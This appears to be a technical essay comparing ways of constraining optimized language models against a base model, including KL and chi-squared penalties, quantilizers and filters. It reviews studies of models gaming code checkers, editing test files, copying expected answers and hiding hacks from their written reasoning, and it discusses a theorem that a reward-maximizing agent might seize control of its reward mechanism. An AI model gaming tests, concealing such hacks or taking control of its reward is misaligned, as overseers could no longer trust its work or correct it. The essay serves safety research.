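For a chatbot that gives a single reply, matching actions and matching states are the same, because the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and training doesn't affect which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two divergences are equal in this case for both KL and chi-squared. If each token counts as a separate action, the equality still holds for KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

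A chi-squared penalty becomes very strict when developers apply it to long replies as a whole, because the chi-squared divergence is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, minus one. The slight change of style described under KL penalties had a KL divergence of 50 nats over a 1,000-token answer, so its chi-squared divergence is at least 5 × 10^21. At that size, the guarantees about reward errors are useless. The switch to refusing everything, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, has a chi-squared divergence of only 99. KL already penalized the style change about eleven times as much as the refusals, and chi-squared makes this imbalance far worse.

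Laidlaw and colleagues expect divergence in actions to differ from divergence in states once developers train language models as agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether it does depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' responses, the two KL divergences are still equal, because the tools respond in the same way to both policies and the probabilities of those responses cancel. The divergences differ if the state is the condition of the outside world, such as the files on a computer. An agent might then read the same files in a different order and leave them unchanged, which would increase a penalty on actions but not one on the resulting files. Conversely, an agent that becomes slightly more likely to skip a backup at each step may eventually lose data that the base policy would have kept.

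A penalty on the state of the world would target that outcome directly, but developers would first have to decide which features of the world to compare. They would also need a discriminator that can estimate ratios for states as complicated as a codebase or an email account. The RLHF experiment involves only single replies, so it tests neither the choice of features nor such a discriminator.

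## When the base model is a poor guide to trusted behaviour

All the constraints so far, whether on outputs or visited states, measure distance from the base model. To keep out harmful behaviour, developers would rather measure distance from what people they trust would do, but the base model only predicts this. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Cohen and colleagues argue that an optimizer can exploit errors in these predictions and that more training data barely helps.

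Let τ be the trusted policy, π₀ the base model and π the policy being trained. Training a predictor makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(π ‖ π₀) small. Even together, these don't guarantee that KL(π ‖ τ) is small, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to a third.

The proof uses a coin. Suppose the trusted policy never plays heads, while the base model and the new policy both play heads 0.5% of the time. The new policy's divergence from the base model is zero, and the trusted policy's is −log 0.995, or 0.005 nats. But the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes plays heads and the trusted policy never does. As heads becomes rarer in the base model and the new policy, the trusted policy's divergence from the base model gets arbitrarily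 close to zero, but the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy stays infinite.

A base model that plays heads 0.5% of the time may be harmless in practice. The 0.5% becomes a problem when heads earns a reward, because a policy that always plays heads has a divergence of only 5.3 nats from this base model.

### A predictor that rules nothing out

The coin shows that the gap can exist. The main argument of Cohen and colleagues is that it should be widest where an optimizer wants it. It has four premises:

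1. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful predictor can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. It is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, because careful prediction favours simple explanations.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe, roughly as "do whatever maximizes the reward".
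4. An optimizer can find behaviour that the predictor has not ruled out and make it common.

If all four hold, a policy can earn near-maximal reward with a small KL divergence from the predictor. Cohen and colleagues also assume that such a policy is dangerous, for example because the surest way to keep getting maximal reward is to take control of the reward mechanism away from humans. They take this assumption from earlier work and don't prove it.

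The formal version of the argument uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. It covers every program that could have produced the data and assigns a program of n bits a prior probability of 2^(−n).

The main theorem shows that once an event happens for the first time, some policy earns as close to the highest achievable reward as one likes. That policy's KL divergence from the predictor, over the agent's whole remaining life, is at most the length of a short description of the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a small constant.

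The proof adds a patch to every program the predictor considers. The patched program behaves like the original until the event occurs, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows that policy. The two programs make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can favour the original. If the patch is Δ bits long, the patched programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's probability. The reward-seeking policy therefore makes any course of action at most 2^Δ times as likely as the predictor does, and its KL divergence from the predictor is at most Δ log 2. For a patch of 100 bits, this bound is about 69 nats, however long the agent runs.

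Neither the trusted people's behaviour nor the amount of training data appears in this limit. More data only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened slightly more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a given time step counts as an event, and some later step always has a very short description, such as "step one trillion". An agent could imitate the base model until then, using none of its KL budget, and use all of it afterwards. They compare the continual arrival of new events to the experience of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

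The theorem is weaker for real models than for the ideal predictor. Solomonoff induction includes programs that search without limit for the best policy, so switching to that policy adds to the KL divergence only once, at the switch. A language model can give substantial probability only to behaviour that its network can compute. If the best strategy needs a series of moves to which the base model gives low probability, each move adds to the KL divergence. The argument should therefore become more relevant as base models become more capable.

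Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can also make reward exploitation worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward output, however unlikely that output was under the base model. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximizing ones, even if the base model imitates the trusted people perfectly. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out any output that has zero probability under the base model.

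### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The raw text predictor Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the base model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

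An ordinary per-token penalty did not work well. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead built a policy that divides a total KL budget for the episode across its tokens. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

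The agents drifted towards silence. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and students tend not to reply when the teacher writes nothing. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish a pattern of silence, and continuing the pattern then used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and so earned more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

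GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% ± 4.1 | Base model, 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% ± 3.6 | Base model, 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% ± 4.3 | 10 nats, 85.7% ± 4.0 |

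Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the base model, as the theory predicts. But they did not check the data, so this is a guess.

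They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the divergence per token. The agents were silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation will look normal.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer a predictor into simple behaviour without moving far from the base model. It doesn't test the premise that high-reward policies are simple because they are high-reward, since silence is simple regardless of its reward and happened to score well here. The outcome was also bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian predictor.

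The empty turns could also come from language models' tendency to repeat themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that phrases become more likely each time they recur, so a few empty turns would make the next one more likely without any careful reasoning about unfamiliar situations. The student's text was sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which nearly always picks the most likely token and so encourages loops. The result may therefore reflect this tendency more than the limits of ideal prediction, though a developer relying on a KL budget would have the same problem either way.

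### A base policy that asks for help

The proposed solution is an imitator that keeps a set of the most credible explanations of the data instead of averaging over all those that fit. It gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

In the coin example, suppose one credible explanation predicts that people never play heads and another predicts that they play heads 1% of the time. The pessimistic imitator then never plays heads, plays tails 99% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time.

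Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the correct description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the trusted people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the trusted people would never do, so no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can do it.

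The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask for help. An earlier theorem shows that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. Requests must therefore become rare, but they may do so slowly. A probability that falls only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of steps is consistent with the theorem, and it would still be about 1% after a million steps.

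Nobody knows how to build this imitator, because finding the credible explanations exactly would mean weighing every possible program. Ordinary training produces one predictor, not the set of alternatives that fit the data equally well. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same explanation. The guarantee also requires the set to include the true description of the trusted people. That description is probably a very long program, so the set would have to be very wide, and its members would often disagree. An earlier design that Cohen posted on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen has the same difficulty. According to a comment there, if the design is cautious enough for people to be confident it is safe, it may always defer to its human mentor.

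Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL constraint but still have the agent defer to a trusted mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a large loss, −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent reliably earns 0.9. A new scheme that would otherwise earn 1 is then worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of the loss below 0.1%. When the agent's expected value falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a mentor. It also follows mentors at random moments, less and less often, to learn from them.

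Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own optimizing policy never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor has. The agent also builds on Solomonoff induction, so it can't run on a real computer either.

### Filters and ceilings around a fallible predictor

The proof of the main theorem bounds the probability ratio of every output, not just its average logarithm, so the argument applies to more than KL penalties.

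This problem applies most strongly to a threshold on the likelihood of whole outputs. If the reward-seeking policy always acts the same way and the patch is 100 bits long, the policy's actions have a total surprisal of at most 69 nats. Any cap on total surprisal loose enough for ordinary text therefore also allows those actions.

A floor on each token's probability can do better. In the coin example, a floor of 1% removes heads and restores the trusted policy exactly. In general, whether a floor works depends on how the unlikely behaviour begins. A switch to that behaviour with a total log-probability of −10 nats might be a single token with a probability of one in 22,000, which most floors would block, or ten tokens with a probability of 37% each, which nearly all floors would allow.

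A typicality band with a fixed centre would probably exclude long silences, because they are far too predictable. But it would miss a reward-seeking policy that writes varied prose, just as it misses other rare behaviour in ordinary-looking text.

Quantilizers hold up better, provided that q isn't tiny, because they can multiply the base model's probability of any behaviour by at most 1/q. If the base model shows some behaviour once in 485 million outputs, a KL budget of 20 nats lets a policy show it every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 shows it at most once in 4.85 million. However, the 2^(−Δ) in the proof is only a lower bound on the probability that the predictor gives to reward-seeking. If the true probability is much larger, the 1/q limit multiplies that larger number. The limit also has to apply to the agent's whole lifetime, not to each choice separately.

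### Exploits the base model already produces

Cohen and colleagues worry about behaviour so rare that nobody has seen it, but many reference models also exploit rewards at measurable rates. If a reference model uses an exploit with probability p, a trained model can use it every time with a KL divergence from the reference of only log(1/p).

The research group EleutherAI measured the lowest rate here, after fine-tuning OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on solutions that fool flawed code checkers. After one training step, the model succeeded in about 2.9 of every 10,000 attempts at exploit types it had not trained on. That figure is based on two successes, and the prompts included hints on how to fool each checker.

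In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested several models on HumanEval, showing them some of the tests and hiding others. Before any further training, exploits such as copying expected answers into the code made up 3% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, and 4% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model labelled the solutions, and it agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially, so rates this low may include many false alarms.

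The exploitation rate also depends heavily on the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on a model trained to follow assigned rules of character. Before reinforcement learning, the model exploited 0.5% of a set of coding problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions. Its rate was 23% on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of tasks that invite gaming the grader.

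Finished models also exploit tasks, which matters if a developer uses one as the reference for another round of training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports an average exploit rate of 6.5% for frontier models on tasks with tools.

| Reference model and task | Exploit rate | KL divergence of always exploiting | Highest rate under a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, flawed code checkers | 0.03% | 8.1 nats | 0.3% |
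| Character-trained model, ImpossibleBench | 0.5% | 5.3 nats | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 3% | 3.5 nats | 30% |
| Frontier models, tasks with tools | 6.5% | 2.7 nats | 65% |
| Character-trained model, School of Reward Hacks | 23% | 1.5 nats | 100% |

A budget of 10 nats per answer would let any of these exploits take over completely, and a typical KL penalty would let them nearly take over. If exploiting earns one point more than everything else and the penalty weight is 0.1, the optimal policy exploits 86% of the time even in the first row. A ceiling of 10 allows a complete takeover only in the last row.

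Training may not reach that optimum. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and noted when at least half of a model's samples first exploited the loophole. A higher initial rate of exploitation didn't necessarily make this happen sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem, and it varied between runs of the same recipe. More samples per problem tended to make it happen sooner, probably because a rare exploit then has more chances to appear and be rewarded.

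Khalifa and colleagues also trained eight models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles where the model could edit the test file. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a cheating rate of 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model's rate stayed near zero throughout. A low measured cheating rate in the reference model is therefore weak evidence that it won't learn to cheat if its training data contained exploits.

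Knowledge of an exploit can also come from the prompt. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) described several hacks to four open models and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to hack at most of the KL weights tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). At the higher weight, the models more often hacked without mentioning it in their written reasoning. This may be because a long stretch of reasoning has far more tokens to penalize than a short hack, so the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the reference model would write while the final code changed.

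Developers can directly lower the base rate of exploitation, which helps under any constraint. Filtering the fine-tuning data, as Khalifa and colleagues did, requires checking each example reliably, but only once. Repairing the tasks also works. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, better-protected graders and tighter file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded.

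### Safety on average

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls for a base distribution that could be sampled many times without producing a bad output. Few of the models above would qualify. A defender of quantilizers can reply that this is stricter than necessary, because the base distribution only has to be safe on average. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so the base model can sometimes misbehave if the misbehaviour is mild or rare enough.

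This is a good reply for ordinary exploits. If 3% of outputs contain an exploit that does one point of harm, the average harm is 0.03, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises it to at most 0.3. That may well be less than the real improvement from selection. The reply doesn't apply to a KL penalty or a likelihood threshold, which have no such ceiling.

The guarantee works less well for disasters, because the average hidden cost is hard to establish. A commenter on the same post points out that the guarantee needs a limit on the hidden cost, and the person who replied doubts that useful limits exist. Strictly, only the average has to be limited, but without a maximum, one unseen output could account for most of it. Suppose a disaster has a hidden cost of a million points and developers want it to add no more than 0.01 to the average. Its probability must then be no higher than one in 100 million.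 Developers would need about 300 million samples without a disaster to be 95% confident of that from testing alone.

EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of rare exploits with fewer samples by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, this underestimated the true rate by a factor of up to about 100,000, because most of the early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and the method sampled a different kind of reasoning. The trend in the estimates still helped predict which exploits would later become common, although the test mostly compared a model trained to exploit with models that were not.

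The average also has to be the base model's own. In the coin example, if heads loses 1,000 points, the trusted people lose an average of zero, while a predictor only 0.005 nats away loses an average of 5. A model that predicts safe people well is not necessarily safe on average. Developers also can't sample the situations that worry Cohen and colleagues, because those have not happened yet.

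## The constraints compared on one worked example

We can calculate exactly what each constraint permits in an invented case with five kinds of output. The base model gives short answers of about 40 tokens, so an ordinary answer has a surprisal of about 100 nats.

| Kind of output | Base share | Proxy reward | True reward | Surprisal of each string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | about 100 nats |
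| Good answers | 0.0989 | 2 | 2 | about 100 nats |
| Fluent exploits | 0.001 | 5 | −10 | about 100 nats |
| One repetitive string | 0.0001 | 3 | −5 | 9.2 nats |
| One string of gibberish | e^(−1000) | 100 | −20 | 1,000 nats |

The base model averages 1.10 points of proxy reward and 1.09 of true reward. The two rewards correlate at 0.30 over its outputs, so the proxy reward meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, though it is a weak one.

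### Filters

With no constraint, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward always writes the gibberish. A floor of −120 on the log-probability of the whole output excludes only the gibberish, so the policy switches to exploits and its average true reward is −10. A typicality band from 90 to 110 nats also excludes the repetitive string, but the result is the same because the policy would not have written that string anyway.

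Raising the floor doesn't help, because each exploit is as probable as any single good answer. A floor that excludes the exploits also excludes the good answers. Exploits are rarer as a group only because there are fewer of them (still about 10^40). With the floor at −50, only the repetitive string is left, and its true reward is −5.

### Limits on change

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each output it keeps ten times as likely as under the base model, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 9. The fairest way to compare the other policies with it is to maximize each one's proxy reward within the same divergence limits.

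For KL, this requires a penalty coefficient of about 0.58. Each point of proxy reward then multiplies an output's weight by 5.6, which gives the plain answers a total weight of 5.1, the good answers 3.1 and the exploits 5.6. The exploits' share of the probability rises from 0.1% to 41%.

Under the chi-squared limit, an output's probability ratio rises linearly with its reward, by 9.3 per point. The ratio is 0.04 for plain answers, 9.3 for good ones and 37 for exploits, so exploits make up 3.7% of outputs.

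The quantilizer keeps the top tenth of the base distribution, which contains all the good answers, the exploits and the repetitive string. Both the quantilizer and best-of-10 can make an output at most ten times as likely as it is under the base model.

| Policy | Plain | Good | Exploits | Repetitive string | Average proxy | Average true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
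| Floor of −120, or band of 90–110 nats | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| Floor of −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 | −5 |
| KL of 2.30 nats | 37% | 23% | 41% | 0.13% | 2.85 | −3.25 |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 4.0% | 92% | 3.7% | 0.19% | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| Best-of-10 | 35% | 64% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 2.03 | 1.87 |

The KL policy and the quantilizer have the same average log-ratio, 2.30. Every output of the quantilizer has that log-ratio, but in the KL policy it is −0.9 for plain answers, 0.8 for good ones and 6.0 for exploits, so the plain answers offset part of what the exploits add to the average. According to *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), a KL limit works almost like a ceiling on the ratio when the log-ratio stays close to its average for nearly all of the policy's outputs. The KL policy is far from meeting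 this condition. Its chi-squared divergence is about 165, far above the limit of 9.

Comparing the constraints at equal divergence may be unfair to KL, since a developer would probably choose a different KL weight. But even the best KL weight, about 4.4, gives an average true reward of only 1.093, compared with 1.087 for the base model. The best chi-squared weight gives 1.52, and the best N, 20, gives 1.63.

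This example favors the quantilizer, because the outputs that beat a plain answer happen to make up exactly a tenth of the base distribution. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer would average 1.44, and at q = 0.01 only 0.73.

The ranking also depends on the measure of success. By win rate against the base model, which Sriraman and Block prefer, the quantilizer scores 94%, chi-squared 89%, best-of-10 77% and KL 38%, counting ties as half a win. Chi-squared is now well ahead of best-of-10 because win rate doesn't account for how bad an exploit is. Sriraman and Block prove that a chi-squared penalty can do arbitrarily worse than a quantilizer by this measure, but the difference is small in this example.

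### Pass or fail

Much of the damage comes from the exploits' high score. If developers replace the proxy with a pass for any output that scores at least 2 and a fail for the rest, the KL policy, the chi-squared policy and the quantilizer become identical at these limits. All three produce only passing outputs, in the base model's proportions, and average 1.87. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* asked whether the theory supports pass/fail grading, and in this example it does.

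Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a general version for a common training method, which collects a model's attempts and trains it to imitate the successful ones. Done exactly, this yields the best policy within a chi-squared distance of the original that is set by the data. The method can't lower the success rate, but it changes very little when all choices succeed about equally often. For example, if a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

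That guarantee covers success as the developers defined it, so the choice of pass mark matters. In Russo's example with 100 options, one reliably gives a high reward and the other 99 are erratic and worse on average. Raising the pass mark favours the reliable option up to a point. Beyond that, the erratic options pass more often and true performance drops below its starting level. In the worked example, a pass mark of 3 would leave only exploits and the repetitive string, for an average of −9.5.

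### Bounds for any rare event

The same comparison applies to any event, such as "the answer contains an exploit", however many strings belong to it. The event has probability δ under the base model and p under the new policy.

For KL, replace each output with a record of whether the event happened. Merging outputs this way can't increase the divergence, so a policy with a KL divergence of K satisfies

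K ≥ p log(p/δ) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − δ)]

The right-hand side is at least p log(1/δ) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is never more than log 2. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/δ)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states this bound for any pair of distributions and any event.

For chi-squared, write the divergence as the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y) over all outputs. After the same merging, the event alone contributes (p − δ)²/δ. If the total is at most D, then

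p ≤ δ + √(Dδ)

For a quantilizer, the bound follows directly from the ceiling on each output:

p ≤ δ/q

| Base probability δ | KL of 2.30 nats | Chi-squared of 9 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| One in a million | 22% | 0.30% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | 14% | 0.0095% | 0.000001% |

The first row applies to the exploits in the worked example. The KL policy, at 41%, comes close to its bound, while the chi-squared policy stays well below it because most of its divergence comes from good answers.

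Under KL, making the event a million times rarer reduces the bound only threefold. Russo derives that, for a rare action, the KL limit shrinks like 1/log(1/δ) and the chi-squared limit like √δ. His leading term for KL, K/log(1/δ), gives 17% for a one-in-a-million event. The exact maximum is 20%, so the version with log 2 is safer for realistic probabilities.

Between chi-squared and a fixed ceiling lies a whole family of limits. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives a bound for each power α > 1 of the probability ratio w:

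p ≤ (E₀[w^α])^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α)

where E₀ averages over the base model's outputs. At α = 2 this is essentially the chi-squared bound, and as α grows it approaches the largest ratio times δ. Suppose a limit on the average of w^α is just loose enough to allow the quantilizer. The bound is then (δ/q)^(1 − 1/α), which for an event of one in a million is 0.32% at α = 2 and 0.018% at α = 4. Developers could in principle choose a penalty between the two, although the higher powers would be hard to estimate from samples.

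*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, a KL limit of K nats also keeps their average from changing by more than M√(K/2). This bound doesn't help in the worked example, where K is 2.30 and the formula gives 1.07M, because an average can't change by more than M anyway. The bound becomes useful only well below 2 nats.

### Changing the case

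Three changes to the case alter the ranking. The limits stay at 2.30 nats, 9 and a ratio of 10.

In the first case, the base model has no bad outputs, but it gives a good answer only once in 100,000 attempts and a plain one otherwise. In the second, exploits replace enough of the plain answers to make up 5% of the base model's outputs. In the third, the base model's outputs keep their original shares, but exploits and the repetitive string score only 2.1, barely above good answers. The table shows average true reward.

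| Policy | Original case | Rare good answers | Common exploits | Exploits barely ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Band of 90–110 nats | −10 | 2.00 | −10 | −10 |
| KL of 2.30 nats | −3.25 | 1.25 | −8.67 | 1.68 |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 1.50 | 1.01 | −6.01 | 1.86 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.52 | 1.00 | −3.02 | 1.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | −4.01 | 1.87 |

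When good answers are rare and no answers are bad, the filter is best and the quantilizer is nearly useless, since it raises the share of good answers only from 0.001% to 0.01%. The KL constraint raises it to 25%. The bounds on rare events limit good behaviour as much as bad, so the constraint that best contains a rare exploit also most slows the uptake of a rare improvement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, illustrates this with a line of squares. The recorded policy nearly always steps left, but reaching the goal requires many steps right. Keeping the new policy's action probabilities close to the recorded ones prevents it from reaching the goal reliably, whereas a rule that only forbids actions absent from the data lets it learn the best route.

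When exploits make up 5% of outputs, every method does worse than the base model. The correlation between proxy and true reward is now −0.90, so the score no longer counts as a proxy. No value of q makes a quantilizer better than the base model. With q fixed at 0.1, selection improves true reward only while exploits make up less than about 0.8% of the base model's outputs. Some exploit rates measured in real models are higher, including the 6.5% for frontier models on tasks with tools. The 0.8% threshold depends on the invented rewards, though, and a milder exploit would raise it.

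When exploits score barely above good answers, the KL policy's result improves from −3.25 to 1.68, and chi-squared nearly matches the quantilizer. Under both KL and chi-squared, such a small score gap favours exploits only slightly. The quantilizer's result doesn't change, because it uses only the ranking. The filter still returns only exploits, because it maximizes score and exploits still score highest. If the exploits' score fell to 1.9, the filter would return only good answers and beat every other method.

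### Filters combined with limits

Developers can also use a filter and a limit together. In the original case, adding the band of 90 to 110 nats to the quantilizer removes the repetitive string but raises the average true reward only from 1.87 to 1.88. The band matters more if the string is disastrous. If its true reward were −10,000, the quantilizer alone would average −8.1, because it produces the string once in a thousand outputs. With the band, the average would still be 1.88.

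Adding the band to a KL limit can also improve the result. Suppose the exploits' score falls to 2.1 and all other scores stay the same, including the repetitive string's 3 points. The KL policy then writes the string 10% of the time and averages 1.08, about the same as the base model. Using the band to exclude the string raises the average to 1.70.

Constraining likelihood or typicality doesn't remove the exploits. A detector trained to recognize them might, but it will probably miss some. If it catches 90% of exploiting strings, the exploits it misses make up a share of 0.0001 of the base model's outputs.

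| Policy | Exploits without detector | Exploits with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer within the band | 100% | 100% |
| KL of 2.30 nats | 41% | 27% |
| Chi-squared of 9 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |

When a detector is the only safeguard, a maximizer moves to the exploits the detector misses. Under a ceiling on the ratio, an imperfect detector reduces exploitation in proportion to what it catches, so the two together are far more useful than the detector alone.

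The order of the two steps affects the ceiling. If a filter admits only half of the base model's outputs, and developers then quantilize the rest with q = 0.1, some outputs can become 20 times as likely as they were under the base model. To keep the ceiling at 10, developers would need to sample from the best fifth of the admitted outputs.

*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question posted on LessWrong, suggests filtering on the proxy score. In the original case, discarding the top 1% by score and sampling from the next tenth gives 1.90, and discarding exactly the top 0.11% gives 1.99. The ceiling of 10 still holds. But if good answers were rare, the same cutoff would discard all of them.

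Published experiments have mostly tested softer combinations. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds a penalty for unfamiliar outputs to best-of-N. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the base model's typical answers, then uses the network's error on a new answer to measure unfamiliarity. The paper argues that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they discourage unusual outputs even when the reward model judges them correctly.

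The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-512 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Much of this gain came from avoiding the decline in accuracy at large N. When each method used its best N, accuracy was 82.6% with the penalty and 79.3% without it. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks on which the small network had not trained, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model's score lowered accuracy on those tasks even with the penalty.

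This measure of familiarity differs from surprisal, so it might catch some fluent exploits that pass a likelihood threshold. It probably wouldn't catch exploits the base model produces often, since the network would learn to treat them as typical.

### What each constraint preserves, excludes and admits

| Constraint | Preserves | Excludes | Admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on whole-output likelihood | Plausibility under the base model, but no frequencies | Gibberish; ordinary answers too if the floor is strict | Fluent exploits and loops, at any rate |
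| Typicality band with a fixed centre | The usual level of surprisal | Gibberish and loops | Fluent exploits, at any rate |
| KL limit of K | Proportions among outputs with equal scores | Only what the base model never produces | A rare event at a rate of up to (K + log 2)/log(1/δ) |
| Chi-squared limit of D | Proportions among outputs with equal scores | What the base model never produces, and low scorers if the limit is loose | A rare event at a rate of up to δ + √(Dδ) |
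| Quantilizer | Proportions within the best-scoring fraction q | Everything below the cutoff | Anything above it, at up to 1/q times its base rate |
| Best-of-N | Proportions among outputs with equal scores | Nothing the base model produces, though low scorers become very rare | Anything, at up to N times its base rate |
| Occupancy-measure penalty | Roughly how often the policy visits each state | States the base policy never visits | Harmful states the base policy already visits, at rates that depend on the divergence |
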